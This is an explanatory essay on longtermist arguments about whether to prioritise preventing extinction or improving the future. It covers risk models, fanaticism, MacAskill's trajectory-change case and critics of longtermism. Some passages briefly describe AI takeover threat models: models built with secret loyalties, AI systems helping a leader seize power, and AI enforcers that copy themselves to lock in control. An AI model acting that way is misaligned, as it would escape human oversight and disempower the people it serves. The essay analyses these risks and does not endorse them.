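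### Why the level of risk cancels out

Thorstad starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, each carries the same risk of extinction *r*, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Weighting each century by the chance of surviving it gives the expected value of the future:

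*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.

At a risk of 20% a century, the whole future is worth only 4*v*. At 0.1% it is worth 999*v*.

Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and has no effect on later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* for everything after it, which comes to *v* ÷ *r*. The programme therefore adds

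*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*.

If *r* is 20% and *f* is 10%, the risk falls to 18% and the chance of survival rises from 80% to 82%. Since survival is worth 5*v*, the expected value of the future rises from 4*v* to 4.1*v*, a gain of 0.1*v*, or a tenth of the value of a century. If *r* is only 1%, the same 10% cut lowers it to 0.9%, but survival is worth 100*v*, so the gain is again 0.1*v*.

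When *r* is higher, a 10% cut removes more risk, but a later catastrophe is also more likely to destroy whatever the programme saved. These effects offset each other exactly, so pessimism about risk doesn't change the value of the cut. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than *v*.

The higher a donor thinks the risk is, the less each basis point of risk reduction is worth. Its value is 0.0001 × *v* ÷ *r*. With ten billion lives in each century, that is 100 million lives when *r* is 1% but only 5 million when *r* is 20%. On this model, someone who wants to persuade a longtermist to fund this work would do better to argue that the risk is low.

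Some changes to the model raise the value of the cut, but usually not by enough. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 0.5*v*. If value grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed, the cut is worth 60.5*v*. With cubic growth and a risk of 0.02%, it would be worth 75 billion *v*. A programme that reduced a 20% risk by a tenth in every century, not just this one, would be worth five-ninths of *v*.

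### The time of perils

A small cut in existential risk is again worth a great deal if the risk is high now but soon falls and stays low. The period of high risk is called the "time of perils", a name that comes from Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations that acquire dangerous technology and either learn to control it or perish. Thorstad calculated the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming a risk of 20% a century during that period.

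| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* |

A small cut in risk is worth so much only if the period of high risk is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same risk every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

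This is why Open Philanthropy's case for putting existential risk first leaned on a safer period to come, as Cotra told 80,000 Hours.

### Will the risk fall?

Pessimists think existential risk is high because technology has given people new ways to destroy themselves, and future technology could create more. The dangers that worry people most today were mostly unimaginable a hundred years ago, so anyone who expects the risk to fall sharply needs to explain why it would.

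Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague, so he tests one part of it, greater unity between nations. A country with 5% of the world's people would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction if it began to care equally about everyone. That seems too small a change to cut the risk from 20% to 0.01%, a 2,000-fold reduction.

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise argument with an economic model. As people get richer in the model, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available. But the model's risk comes from consumption, whereas the risks from AI and engineered pathogens come from advances in technology, which also supply the tools for safety. The result also depends on societies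 spending the ideal amount on safety, and real countries have an incentive to let others pay for it.

Space settlement would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates existential risk over a century at one in 10,000 from all natural causes together, compared with one in six overall. A few colonists on Mars probably couldn't stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth, and a spaceship could carry a pathogen there. The distances between stars might eventually give people years of warning, but interstellar settlement is many millennia away.

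Cotra looked for the most cautious story in which space settlement leads to lasting safety. She found a version with biological humans "fairly dicey to defend", because their ships would have to carry a self-sustaining colony through dust that can wreck a fast-moving craft, and the home planet would get little return on the expense. Small probes carrying uploaded human minds raised fewer problems, and one motivated company might be able to launch them. The cautious story therefore depends on digital minds, which many people find less plausible than rockets.

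Aligned superintelligence could end the period of high risk more directly than space settlement. Bostrom has suggested that a single entity in charge of civilisation could manage existential risks, and Thorstad leaves this argument unanswered because it raises too many questions for one paper. Such a system could monitor laboratories and block hostile AI, the sources of most of the risk. It might also arrive within decades, which would keep the period of high risk short.

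Making the safety last would be difficult because the system and all its successors would have to stay aligned for thousands of centuries. If one system or its owners had enough power to stop everyone else from doing anything dangerous, that could itself be a permanent loss of human control. If several systems shared power, they would have to keep the peace indefinitely. These doubts make it unreasonable to count on a safe future, but they don't make its probability negligible. If someone gives it a 10% chance, the expected value is still about a tenth of an astronomical number.

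### Three disputed assumptions

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applied similar reasoning to other people's published estimates.

In the first estimate, Bostrom wrote that if the Earth could support 10¹⁶ more lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this concerns cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time in the next billion years, while people today mostly affect the risk in their own century. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting ten million centuries, the risk has to average less than about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than a pessimist's estimate for this century. If the present generation faces a one-in-ten risk, the next 100,000 generations would have to face none to bring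 the average down to one in a million.

Ord replied in the EA Forum discussion of *Three mistakes* that a donor doesn't have to cause this fall in risk, as long as there is some chance that it happens. He suggested that one in a million would be enough, thought the real chance was much higher, and pointed out that the nautilus family has survived for 500 million years. Nautiluses don't invent things that could wipe them out, so their survival is weak evidence about engineered risks. One in a million is also too low for a future confined to Earth, since it would cut the value of a basis point from a trillion lives to a million. But Ord is right that the fall in risk doesn't have to be certain. With a 1% chance of lasting safety, a basis point is still worth about ten billion lives.

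Thorstad also objects that estimates for one danger ignore all the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie valued a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would reduce biological risk by 1%, assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years with ten billion people. Under the middle of their three estimates of how common biological catastrophes are, the programme cost $18–50 per year of life saved. If total existential risk is 20% a century, the cost rises to $7,100–20,000, because something else will probably kill the people the programme saves. If, in addition, the programme works only in this century, the cost rises to $35,000–100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for global health is about $100.

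Ord accepted that persistently high risk would lower the benefit of acting now from "overwhelming" to "large", but he considered that assumption more contentious than assuming humanity will last as long as a typical species. Another commenter asked why, and called this the main point of disagreement. The estimated benefit also depends heavily on small chances of a very long future. If humanity has a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus, that chance alone adds 1.25 million years to its expected future, more than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed in total.

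The last dispute is about how many people will live in the future. Longtermists usually base their estimates on how many people a planet or galaxy could hold, while demographers base theirs on how many children people are likely to have. Women worldwide had more than five children each on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66, below the level needed to replace each generation. On that projection, at most 20–30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

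Groups that have many children could reverse the decline, although their birth rates are falling too. Digital minds might also multiply to fill the available space if programmed to. Ord thinks that adding scenarios of permanent population decline would hardly change the expected value. The arithmetic supports him, because a donor who is 99% sure of the projected decline still has to count 1% of 10¹⁶.

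### Effects that fade

Later extinction is only one way for a good deed to stop mattering, and Tarsney's model in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* includes others. Forecasts tend to get worse over longer periods, and researchers have no body of truly long-range predictions to check. Tarsney therefore assumes a constant yearly probability *r* of a "nullifying event", after which it makes no difference whether humanity survived the next thousand years. For example, a later catastrophe could kill everyone, or, if humanity had already died out, another intelligent species could evolve or arrive from elsewhere and take its place.

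The expected value of an intervention is then

*p* × ∫ *V*(*t*) × *e*^(−*rt*) d*t*,

where *p* is the amount by which it raises the chance of surviving the next thousand years, *V*(*t*) is the value of civilisation in year *t* after that, and *e*^(−*rt*) is the chance that no nullifying event has happened yet.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. A health programme would give people 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The alternative is to spend the money on reducing existential risk. Tarsney supposes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else for a thousand years, the chance of survival would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ (*p*). This deliberately pessimistic estimate implies a price of $5 quadrillion per basis point, half a million times the most that Greaves and MacAskill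 thought a basis point would cost.

If people stay on Earth and enjoy six billion years of healthy life annually, the existential risk grant is worth 0.00012 healthy years for each year its effect lasts. The grant matches the health programme only if the effect lasts about 83 million years, which requires *r* to be below 1.2 in 100 million. With space settlement at a tenth of the speed of light, civilisation grows so fast that *r* only has to be below 1.35 in 10,000, or about 1.3% a century. Thorstad recalculated this threshold assuming that each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before anyone leaves for the next star, and it fell to about 0.15% a century.

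Tarsney doesn't think anyone should rely on a single value of *r*. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that people settle space and, if they do, one chance in a thousand that nullifying events happen less than once in a million years. The existential risk grant is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. Tarsney then adds a one-in-a-million chance that settlers surround stars with computers running digital minds, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that they travel at 80% of the speed of light, which raises the ratio to 160 billion. A reviewer thought some of these probabilities might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney considered overconfident.

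In the model, preventing extinction tends to be worth more than reforming institutions or values, because later generations can't reverse extinction. They can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if nobody does so today.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Most of that 160 billion comes from scenarios that Tarsney considers very unlikely, and the chance that the grant makes any difference is also tiny. The combined probability could be 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that any certain benefit, however good, is worse than any chance, however small, of a large enough prize.

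Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one malaria death for certain or fund research on positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minuscule chance of leading to astronomically many blissful lives in the far future. It therefore has the higher expected value, which many people take as a sign that choosing by expected value is a mistake.

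Wilkinson argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse, partly because they require refusing attractive trades. Saving ten lives with a probability of 99.9% seems better than saving one for certain, and it seems just as reasonable to keep making trades that multiply the number of lives by ten and the probability by 0.999. After about 21,000 such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion. Anyone who wants to avoid fanaticism has to refuse one of these trades, though none of them looks like a mistake.

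Wilkinson also objects to avoiding fanaticism by putting a ceiling on how much value the world can contain. With a ceiling, the worth of a gamble today depends on how close the world already is to it, and therefore on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends an argument of this kind against more recent objections.

These are good reasons not to dismiss small probabilities casually, but they don't show how much confidence a donor should have in a guess of one in a million about Dyson spheres. Tarsney suggests removing the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, to see when the recommendation changes. On the pessimistic figures, it may change after removing a probability of only 10⁻¹⁸ from each end. If $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten million and a long, safe future in space is more likely than not, a donor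 might have to remove 10⁻⁸ or more before the recommendation changes. Open Philanthropy divided its budget between worldviews, so it didn't have to settle the matter.

### Cluelessness

Cluelessness is a different problem because it concerns whether an action will do good or harm in the long run, not just how much. Thorstad gives the example of a driver who might run over either the future founder of a world government or the founder's main opponent. Even if the driver knew which, the government might turn out to be bad.

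The best longtermist reply is that existential risk is an exception. People can identify a dangerous pathogen or a deceptive AI system now, and they can know that preventing extinction keeps the next thousand years possible without predicting those years in detail. The reply does assume that the future will probably be good. If unknown side effects seem equally likely to help or harm, they cancel out in the expected value, leaving the effect the donor can foresee.

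Thorstad responds that researchers overlooked at least three considerations that change the value of this work by orders of magnitude, so they have probably missed others. This is a better reason to distrust the size of the estimated benefit than to doubt that the work is beneficial, since all three of his corrections shrink the benefit without turning it into a harm. Berger's worry that warnings about AI sped up the technology is a stronger reason to doubt that the work is beneficial.

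### How much of the premium is left

The table compares the arithmetical objections. Each century has ten billion lives in every row except the first and the last two. The right-hand column shows how much worse extinction is than a pandemic that kills five billion people but whose survivors rebuild.

| Assumption | One basis point is worth | Extinction compared with the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ lives, no later risk | 1 trillion lives | 2 million times as bad |
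| 20% risk for two centuries, then one in a million | 800 billion | 1.6 million times |
| 1% chance of the row above, otherwise 20% for ever | 8 billion | 16,000 times |
| 20% risk for two centuries, then 0.1% | 800 million | 1,600 times |
| 1% risk for ever | 100 million | 200 times |
| 20% risk for ever | 5 million | 10 times |
| 30 billion more births, no later risk | 3.8 million | 1.6 times |
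| Only people now alive | 800,000 | 1.6 times |

If extinction risk stays high permanently, the expected number of lives saved by reducing it by one basis point falls from a trillion to 5 million. At Greaves and MacAskill's price of $10 billion per basis point, that is still twice as many lives as the same money would save through bed nets. At Cotra's price of $20 billion, bed nets would save just as many.

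Falling birth rates are a stronger objection to prioritizing extinction. If the survivors of the pandemic also have too few children to replace themselves, killing five-eighths of the population prevents five-eighths of all future births. Extinction is then only 1.6 times as bad as the pandemic, the same ratio as when only living people count. Thorstad cites supporting work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, which finds that wars and famines could prevent a number of future lives within one or two orders of magnitude of the number extinction would prevent.

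If a donor rejects fanaticism by ignoring very small probabilities, the weight they give the long future depends on how they group grants. Suppose they ignore any chance below one in a billion, give lasting safety a 1% probability, and estimate that cutting extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) costs $10 billion. A $1 million grant then has a one-in-10-billion chance of securing the long future, so the donor ignores that future completely. A $10 billion programme of 10,000 such grants has a one-in-a-million chance, so the donor keeps the whole premium for the long future. Nobody has a convincing rule for choosing whether to assess the grants separately or together.

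Cluelessness about a grant's effects either leaves the argument from the size of the future intact or defeats it entirely, depending on whether the donor can estimate the grant's net effect on extinction risk. A donor who believes that a grant will, on balance, lower the risk by even a hundredth of a basis point can still multiply that reduction by the number of future lives. But a donor may be able to say only that the grant's effect is somewhere between raising the risk by one basis point and lowering it by two. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the grant's value then lies anywhere from a loss of one trillion lives to a gain of two trillion, and a larger future only widens that range.

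## Longtermist objections to putting survival first

A longtermist can accept that the future may be enormous and still doubt that preventing extinction should come first. Survival keeps a good future possible, but the survivors could still build a mediocre or terrible one, and people alive today may be able to influence which they build. Longtermists use the term "trajectory change" for a lasting change in how good the future is, given that no existential catastrophe occurs. MacAskill, who defended strong longtermism with Greaves and helped launch the FTX Future Fund, now argues that trajectory changes deserve about as much priority as survival.

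### When removing a risk makes things worse

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi split the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 0 marks what would happen if the donor wasted the money, and 1 marks what happens if the donor acts. If a future after existential catastrophe is worth nothing, the action adds

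(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The first term is the action's existential impact and the second is its trajectory impact. Under Maxipok, a donor should consider only the existential impact.

Their main example is a world in which advanced bioweapons give terrorists a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also lock in authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% worse for as long as it lasts. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the government's existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. Expected value falls from 99 to 95, yet following Maxipok would mean choosing the government.

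This result depends on the danger passing within a century. If terrorists had a 1% chance of killing everyone in each of the next six centuries, humanity would have only a 94.1% chance of surviving them without the government, and the government would be slightly better. The example also assumes that nobody ever reforms the government. If later generations undid the damage after a thousand years, the loss would be a tiny fraction of a billion-year future.

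### Are futures either worthless or superb?

A donor could safely ignore trajectory impact if no one could change *K* by much. MacAskill and Assadi trace Maxipok to an assumption they call Dichotomy, which is that likely futures fall into two clusters, one nearly worthless and the other very good, and that no action can move the future outside these clusters. Bostrom had written that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios divide fairly sharply in this way.

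He also suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. Growing wealth might help, because once people have satisfied their selfish wants, even those with only a weak wish to do good could devote most of what they have left to it. But people can go on competing to be the richest, or spend their fortunes building ever more temples. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or refuse to listen to any argument that could change his mind.

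Dichotomy might also hold if value had a low ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi describe a society of 100 billion free and wonderfully happy people, and doubt that anyone should accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of something better still. If such a society is already close to the ceiling, survival would secure most of the value a future could have. But bad futures may not be limited in the same way, because ten times as much suffering seems about ten times as bad, however much there was to begin with. If goodness stops adding up at one happy solar system while suffering keeps adding up across the roughly 10²² star systems within reach, even a tiny chance of the worst future makes survival bad in expectation, and a donor with those values would have little reason to follow Maxipok.

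The best use of matter and energy may also be thousands of times better than any other likely use, which would make everything short of it almost worthless by comparison. Evidence from human experience is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But some experiments suggest that pleasant feelings grow only with the logarithm of whatever causes them. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about whether the best use is that much better.

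Their strongest argument works even if only one use of resources is worth much. Different groups may control different parts of space. If the groups that use their resources in the best way control 30% of all resources, the future is worth about 30% of the best possible future, and a donor could try to raise that share. This is more promising if a few large groups divide space between them. With thousands of groups, the differences might average out, and a donor could do little to change the average.

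### Whether anything but extinction lasts

Tarsney's model favoured preventing extinction over reforming institutions, because later generations can reverse a reform. MacAskill and Assadi reply that advanced AI could make some arrangements permanent, which they call lock-in. An AI system charged with enforcing a constitution could copy itself, store backups in many places and check its current goals against the originals. Star systems may also be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first division of space could last indefinitely. Even temporary power could lead to lock-in, since a dictator who expects to rule for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and by then have AI that makes the regime permanent.

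MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Mogensen disagreed in a discussion that Tremlett (2025) hosted on the EA Forum, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. His gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. He also worried that without lock-in, the effects of improving values and institutions would fade over time. Nobody has data that could settle this, because no institution has ever had an AI enforcer that doesn't tire and can restore itself from a backup.

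A donor who believes that only extinction has lasting effects still has no reason to return to Maxipok. An AI system that killed everyone could build its own civilisation, which would continue the one humans began. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this donor should therefore stop funding AI alignment and fund only work to prevent the end of all civilisation. Anyone who puts AI takeover first already assumes that an outcome can have permanent effects even if civilisation survives.

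### Thirty-six times

MacAskill (2025) quantifies the comparison in *Better Futures* by multiplying the chance that humanity avoids existential catastrophe this century by the value of the future if it does. He measures that value against a "best feasible future", meaning one that is better than all but one in 10,000 of the outcomes he thinks possible.

Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and the future that follows would be worth 10% as much as the best feasible future. Guaranteeing survival would raise the expected value of the future from 8% to 10% of the best feasible, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible without changing the chance of survival would raise it from 8% to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising the value of the future given survival from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

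Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell for the research organisation where MacAskill works, gives a range of other estimates.

| Chance of survival | Value of the future if humanity survives | Gain from guaranteeing survival | Gain from a perfect future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
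| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

The ratio is above 1 whenever the first percentage in a row is higher than the second. If the future is worth 10% of the best possible one, existential risk would have to exceed 90% for survival to be the larger problem. At a risk of 50%, the loss from a poor future is nine times the loss from existential risk.

The 10% is the most questionable number. On the total view, a blissful civilisation that never left the solar system would achieve about one part in 10²² of the value possible across the reachable stars. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill said it seemed wild to gamble such a civilisation on a one-in-10²² chance of filling the stars, and called this the most problematic issue facing classical utilitarianism. Someone who thinks value levels off as good lives are added might say that the solar-system civilisation is worth 90% of the best future.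 With an 80% chance of reaching it, the expected loss from not surviving is more than twice that from a poor future. The case against putting survival first therefore depends on the premise that each further good life adds as much value as the last, the same premise that made extinction look so much worse than other disasters.

MacAskill and Trammell add that a world that needs saving is probably in bad shape. They imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% existential risk and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. On average the future is worth 10%. But if a donor's grant prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run, so the future it saved is worth only 1.9% in expectation. They acknowledge that higher risk could instead go with a more valuable future. For example, if very efficient AI algorithms exist,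 AI takeover is more likely, but a given amount of computing power could also support a better future.

These ratios compare whole problems, whereas a donor pays for small improvements. On the 80% and 10% figures, cutting existential risk by one basis point is worth as much as raising the value of the surviving future by an eighth of a basis point. Nobody has published an estimate of what the latter would cost. Forethought guesses that work on the quality of the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected, but concedes that if the argument fails, it probably fails on tractability. A foundation can stockpile masks or pay for alignment research without anyone's permission, but laws on the rights of AI systems or the ownership of space require governments to agree, often several of them. Some of these questions will also arise only after AI can do much of the work of answering them, and superintelligence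 might arrive before a new field becomes useful.

### What would gain funding

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) puts preventing a seizure of power with AI near the top of its list. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a leader might replace them with AI systems loyal only to him. A developer could build a secret loyalty into a model, or a small group could keep the best AI for strategy and cyberwarfare to itself. Donors could pay for tests of whether models refuse to help with a coup, and for security that limits what even senior executives can do. They could also press governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier. A follower of Maxipok would also fund this work if the dictatorship it prevented would destroy nearly all the future's value. MacAskill's argument also supports funding it to prevent dictatorships that would leave half of that value.

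The status of digital minds would also become a higher priority. Laws could protect AI systems from mistreatment, or let them own themselves and charge for their labour, which might give them less reason to attempt a takeover. In the discussion of MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), Ben West raised the concern that digital minds could soon outnumber people so heavily that giving them rights would immediately disempower humanity. A law granting those rights could then prevent an enormous injustice but also cause what many donors regard as an existential catastrophe.

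Forethought responds to such uncertainty by proposing that early decisions expire. For example, a law on AI rights might lapse after twenty years unless legislators renewed it. The precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, and negotiations on permanent ones started five years later. The promise of a second negotiation helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

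Space matters partly because the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. A donor might pay lawyers to get a new treaty to include a clause making claims outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that nobody knows what the world will look like after advanced AI, and that a treaty signed now could hinder a better one that AI would help to write.

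Forethought's list also includes disasters that humanity would survive, so some of these would rise in the ranking for their effect on later values and institutions, though most present harms would not. When a reader of MacAskill's summary asked why the proposals differed so much from ordinary work on global health, another reader replied that longtermists can't tell how saving lives now affects the far future. The same objection applies to auditing recruitment software unless someone can connect it to a lasting change. MacAskill warns that he has not vetted the proposals deeply and expects many to be misguided or even harmful.

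### Preventing vast suffering

Another group of longtermists wants above all to prevent futures with astronomical amounts of suffering, which they call s-risks. For example, people might create huge numbers of digital minds and treat them as farms now treat animals. Such futures can only happen if some civilisation survives, so work against extinction could make them more likely. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, makes the general point that measures against one risk can increase another.

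How much this matters depends on how heavily a donor weighs suffering. Suppose survival leads to a good future 95% of the time, and 5% of the time to one with as much suffering as the good one has happiness. Survival is worth having unless suffering counts for more than 19 times as much as happiness. MacAskill puts the weight at roughly 4 to 10 after allowing for moral uncertainty, so he would still choose survival here, though a negative utilitarian would not. He suspects that improving good futures is generally the better use of money, because he expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create great evils. He adds that s-risks are so hard to reduce that many people who worked on them have concluded they are clueless about how to help.

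Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, reached a similar ranking in the symposium from a person-affecting view. He sees no gain in creating happy people, but wants anyone who comes to exist to have a good life. Extinction would kill billions, but astronomically more people and digital minds could exist if humanity survives, so he would rather improve their lives. MacAskill objected that the non-identity problem applies here too. St Jules answered with "wide" person-affecting views, on which it is better for a happier person to exist than a different, less happy one, but no better than if neither existed. A longtermist can therefore see no value in adding happy people and still give preventing extinction a low priority.

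### A clearer target with more allies

Nearly everyone wants to avoid dying in a catastrophe, but far fewer people care how their descendants divide up the galaxy, so survival work can win support from governments and voters who have never heard of longtermism. MacAskill accepted this in Tremlett's symposium but thought it counted in favour of his proposals, because governments are likely to spend more on survival as the dangers become obvious and will go on ignoring other problems. He also recalled that work on AI takeover had looked hopeless a decade earlier. Rohin Shah doubted that spending on survival would grow in this way. MacAskill's summary says that existential risk could be high only if people were failing badly to act rationally. Shah replied in a comment that such failure is normal wherever foresight is needed, and that people spend more on their local sports team than on research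 into ageing.

Tyler John, who used to manage emerging technology grants at Longview, raised a more uncomfortable objection. He described trajectory changes as "longterm power grabs by people with a certain set of values", a view he called cynical and oversimplified but roughly his own. In his *Discussion Thread* (2025), Tremlett gave a related reason for preferring survival. He argued that visions of the future he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him today, while most moral outlooks at least support preventing extinction.

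MacAskill tries to address this worry by aiming for "viatopia", a condition in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions after careful reflection. Delaying space settlement or putting expiry dates on laws fits that aim. Choosing a superintelligence's values or helping "responsible" actors gain influence fits it less easily, because somebody has to judge which values are good and which actors are responsible.

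*Beyond Existential Risk* also leaves donors without a replacement for Maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi test the strict claim that, in the most important decisions, any action that is nearly the best overall must also be close to nearly the best at reducing existential risk. The world-government case is a good counterexample to this claim, but a rule of thumb can fail in some cases and still lead to better decisions than the alternatives. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that longtermists work on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, but they do not show that donors would do more good by searching for these than by continuing to try to reduce existential risk.

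### The Existential Choices debate

The EA Forum devoted the week of 17–23 March 2025 to this disagreement. In *Announcing*, Tremlett (2025) asked users to rate, on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, the claim that the next donor or worker would do more good by making "our extinction" less likely than by improving the futures that follow survival. The organiser's round-up, *Best of*, shows the final vote as an image, with no count or average.

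The comments are more informative than a tally because voters disagreed about what they were voting on. Tremlett had defined "our" as covering all intelligent life that originates on Earth. Owen Cotton-Barratt favored better futures because he thought intelligent machines would usually survive an AI catastrophe, even if it killed every human. He still considered AI the most important risk. William Kiely ignored the definition and agreed fairly strongly with the statement. Buck Shlegeris thought improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable.

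Estimates of the risk varied just as widely. In the symposium, Fin Moorhouse put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth dies out this century at much less than 1%. Greg Colbourn, a donor who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put the chance that AI wipes out the biosphere at about 90% without a global moratorium. One critic, in *jackva's quick takes*, thought the debate counterproductive because few projects predictably serve only one of the two goals. The critic also thought that arguing over the choice in public would alienate potential allies.

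Taken literally, Tremlett's definition separates some of the largest longtermist programmes. Preventing an AI takeover counts mainly as improving the future, while preventing a pandemic that kills every human may count as preventing extinction. Mogensen suggested that such a pandemic could be the key extinction scenario, because a species with humanity's kind of technological culture might never evolve again. MacAskill and Trammell think nonhuman life would more likely than not develop a civilisation. If they are right, a longtermist who puts better futures first might keep funding AI safety in full but cut grants to prevent the worst pandemics.

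## Whether concern about extinction displaces present harms

MacAskill and his opponents disagree about how best to help the far future, but neither side's ranking gives much weight to someone police arrest because facial-recognition software misidentified them. Critics outside longtermism raise three objections: putting extinction first is unjust to the people AI harms now, a few wealthy donors have made the choice for everyone, and talk of extinction takes attention and money away from present harms. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a ranking can be unjust even if it diverts no money, and a public vote could produce the same ranking the donors chose.

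### Injustice to people harmed now

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender list present harms that include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care. They write that software for managing workers helps employers underpay them, and that contractors do repetitive and often traumatic work labelling the material that models must learn to avoid. Hanna and Bender consider the extinction scenario imaginary and argue that regulators should instead act on harms like these, which researchers can document.

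Part of their case is that language models can't reason, which is much harder to defend now than when they wrote. But the harms they list don't depend on that claim, since a program that screens tenants can discriminate whether or not it can reason.

A longtermist can accept the whole list and still deny that it determines where a donor should give. The wrongly arrested man has a claim against the police and perhaps the software's maker. Neither that claim nor AI's role in his injury gives him a stronger claim on a stranger's charity than a child who will die of malaria has.

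Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded DAIR, and Torres make a deeper accusation in a 2024 paper. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces the paper, and the two also explained their accusation in a public conversation, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

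Gebru and Torres begin their argument with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to transcend human limits. According to Torres, early twentieth-century eugenicists developed this view when they asked why they should stop at perfecting the human stock if they could create something superior. Later movements added self-improving AI, space settlement and the aim of maximising value, and longtermism combined these into a single vision of how the future should go. Torres says that people who want to build human-level AI quickly and people who fear it will kill everyone mostly share this vision, and disagree mainly about how likely the disaster is. Gebru and Torres conclude that the eugenicists' prejudices survive in the movement, that its systems harm marginalised groups, and that its talk of "safety" helps companies avoid accountability.

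An idea's origins don't show that it is false. Parfit's comparison of the two wars doesn't assume that humans will be enhanced, and Torres agrees that a longtermist need not be a utilitarian. The acronym also groups people with opposite aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Torres's main example of an AI "doomer", wants governments to shut down the AI development that accelerationists want to speed up.

Gebru's point about money is harder to answer. She says that effective altruists put hundreds of millions of dollars into Anthropic and have been among the leading funders of the large AI companies. If longtermists helped build the systems that now harm people, they have done more than neglect the victims, and most people think that someone who contributes to an injury owes the victim more than a bystander does. Berger's worry that warnings about AI sped up the technology would, if correct, also suggest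 that longtermists contributed to the harm.

One version of the charge concerns poor countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy parties in the global North for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". "Ignorant" is unfair to Coefficient Giving, given its support for GiveWell. But the malaria nets GiveWell helps fund don't protect people from online misinformation, which, as the article notes, was a serious problem in Kenya even before language models.

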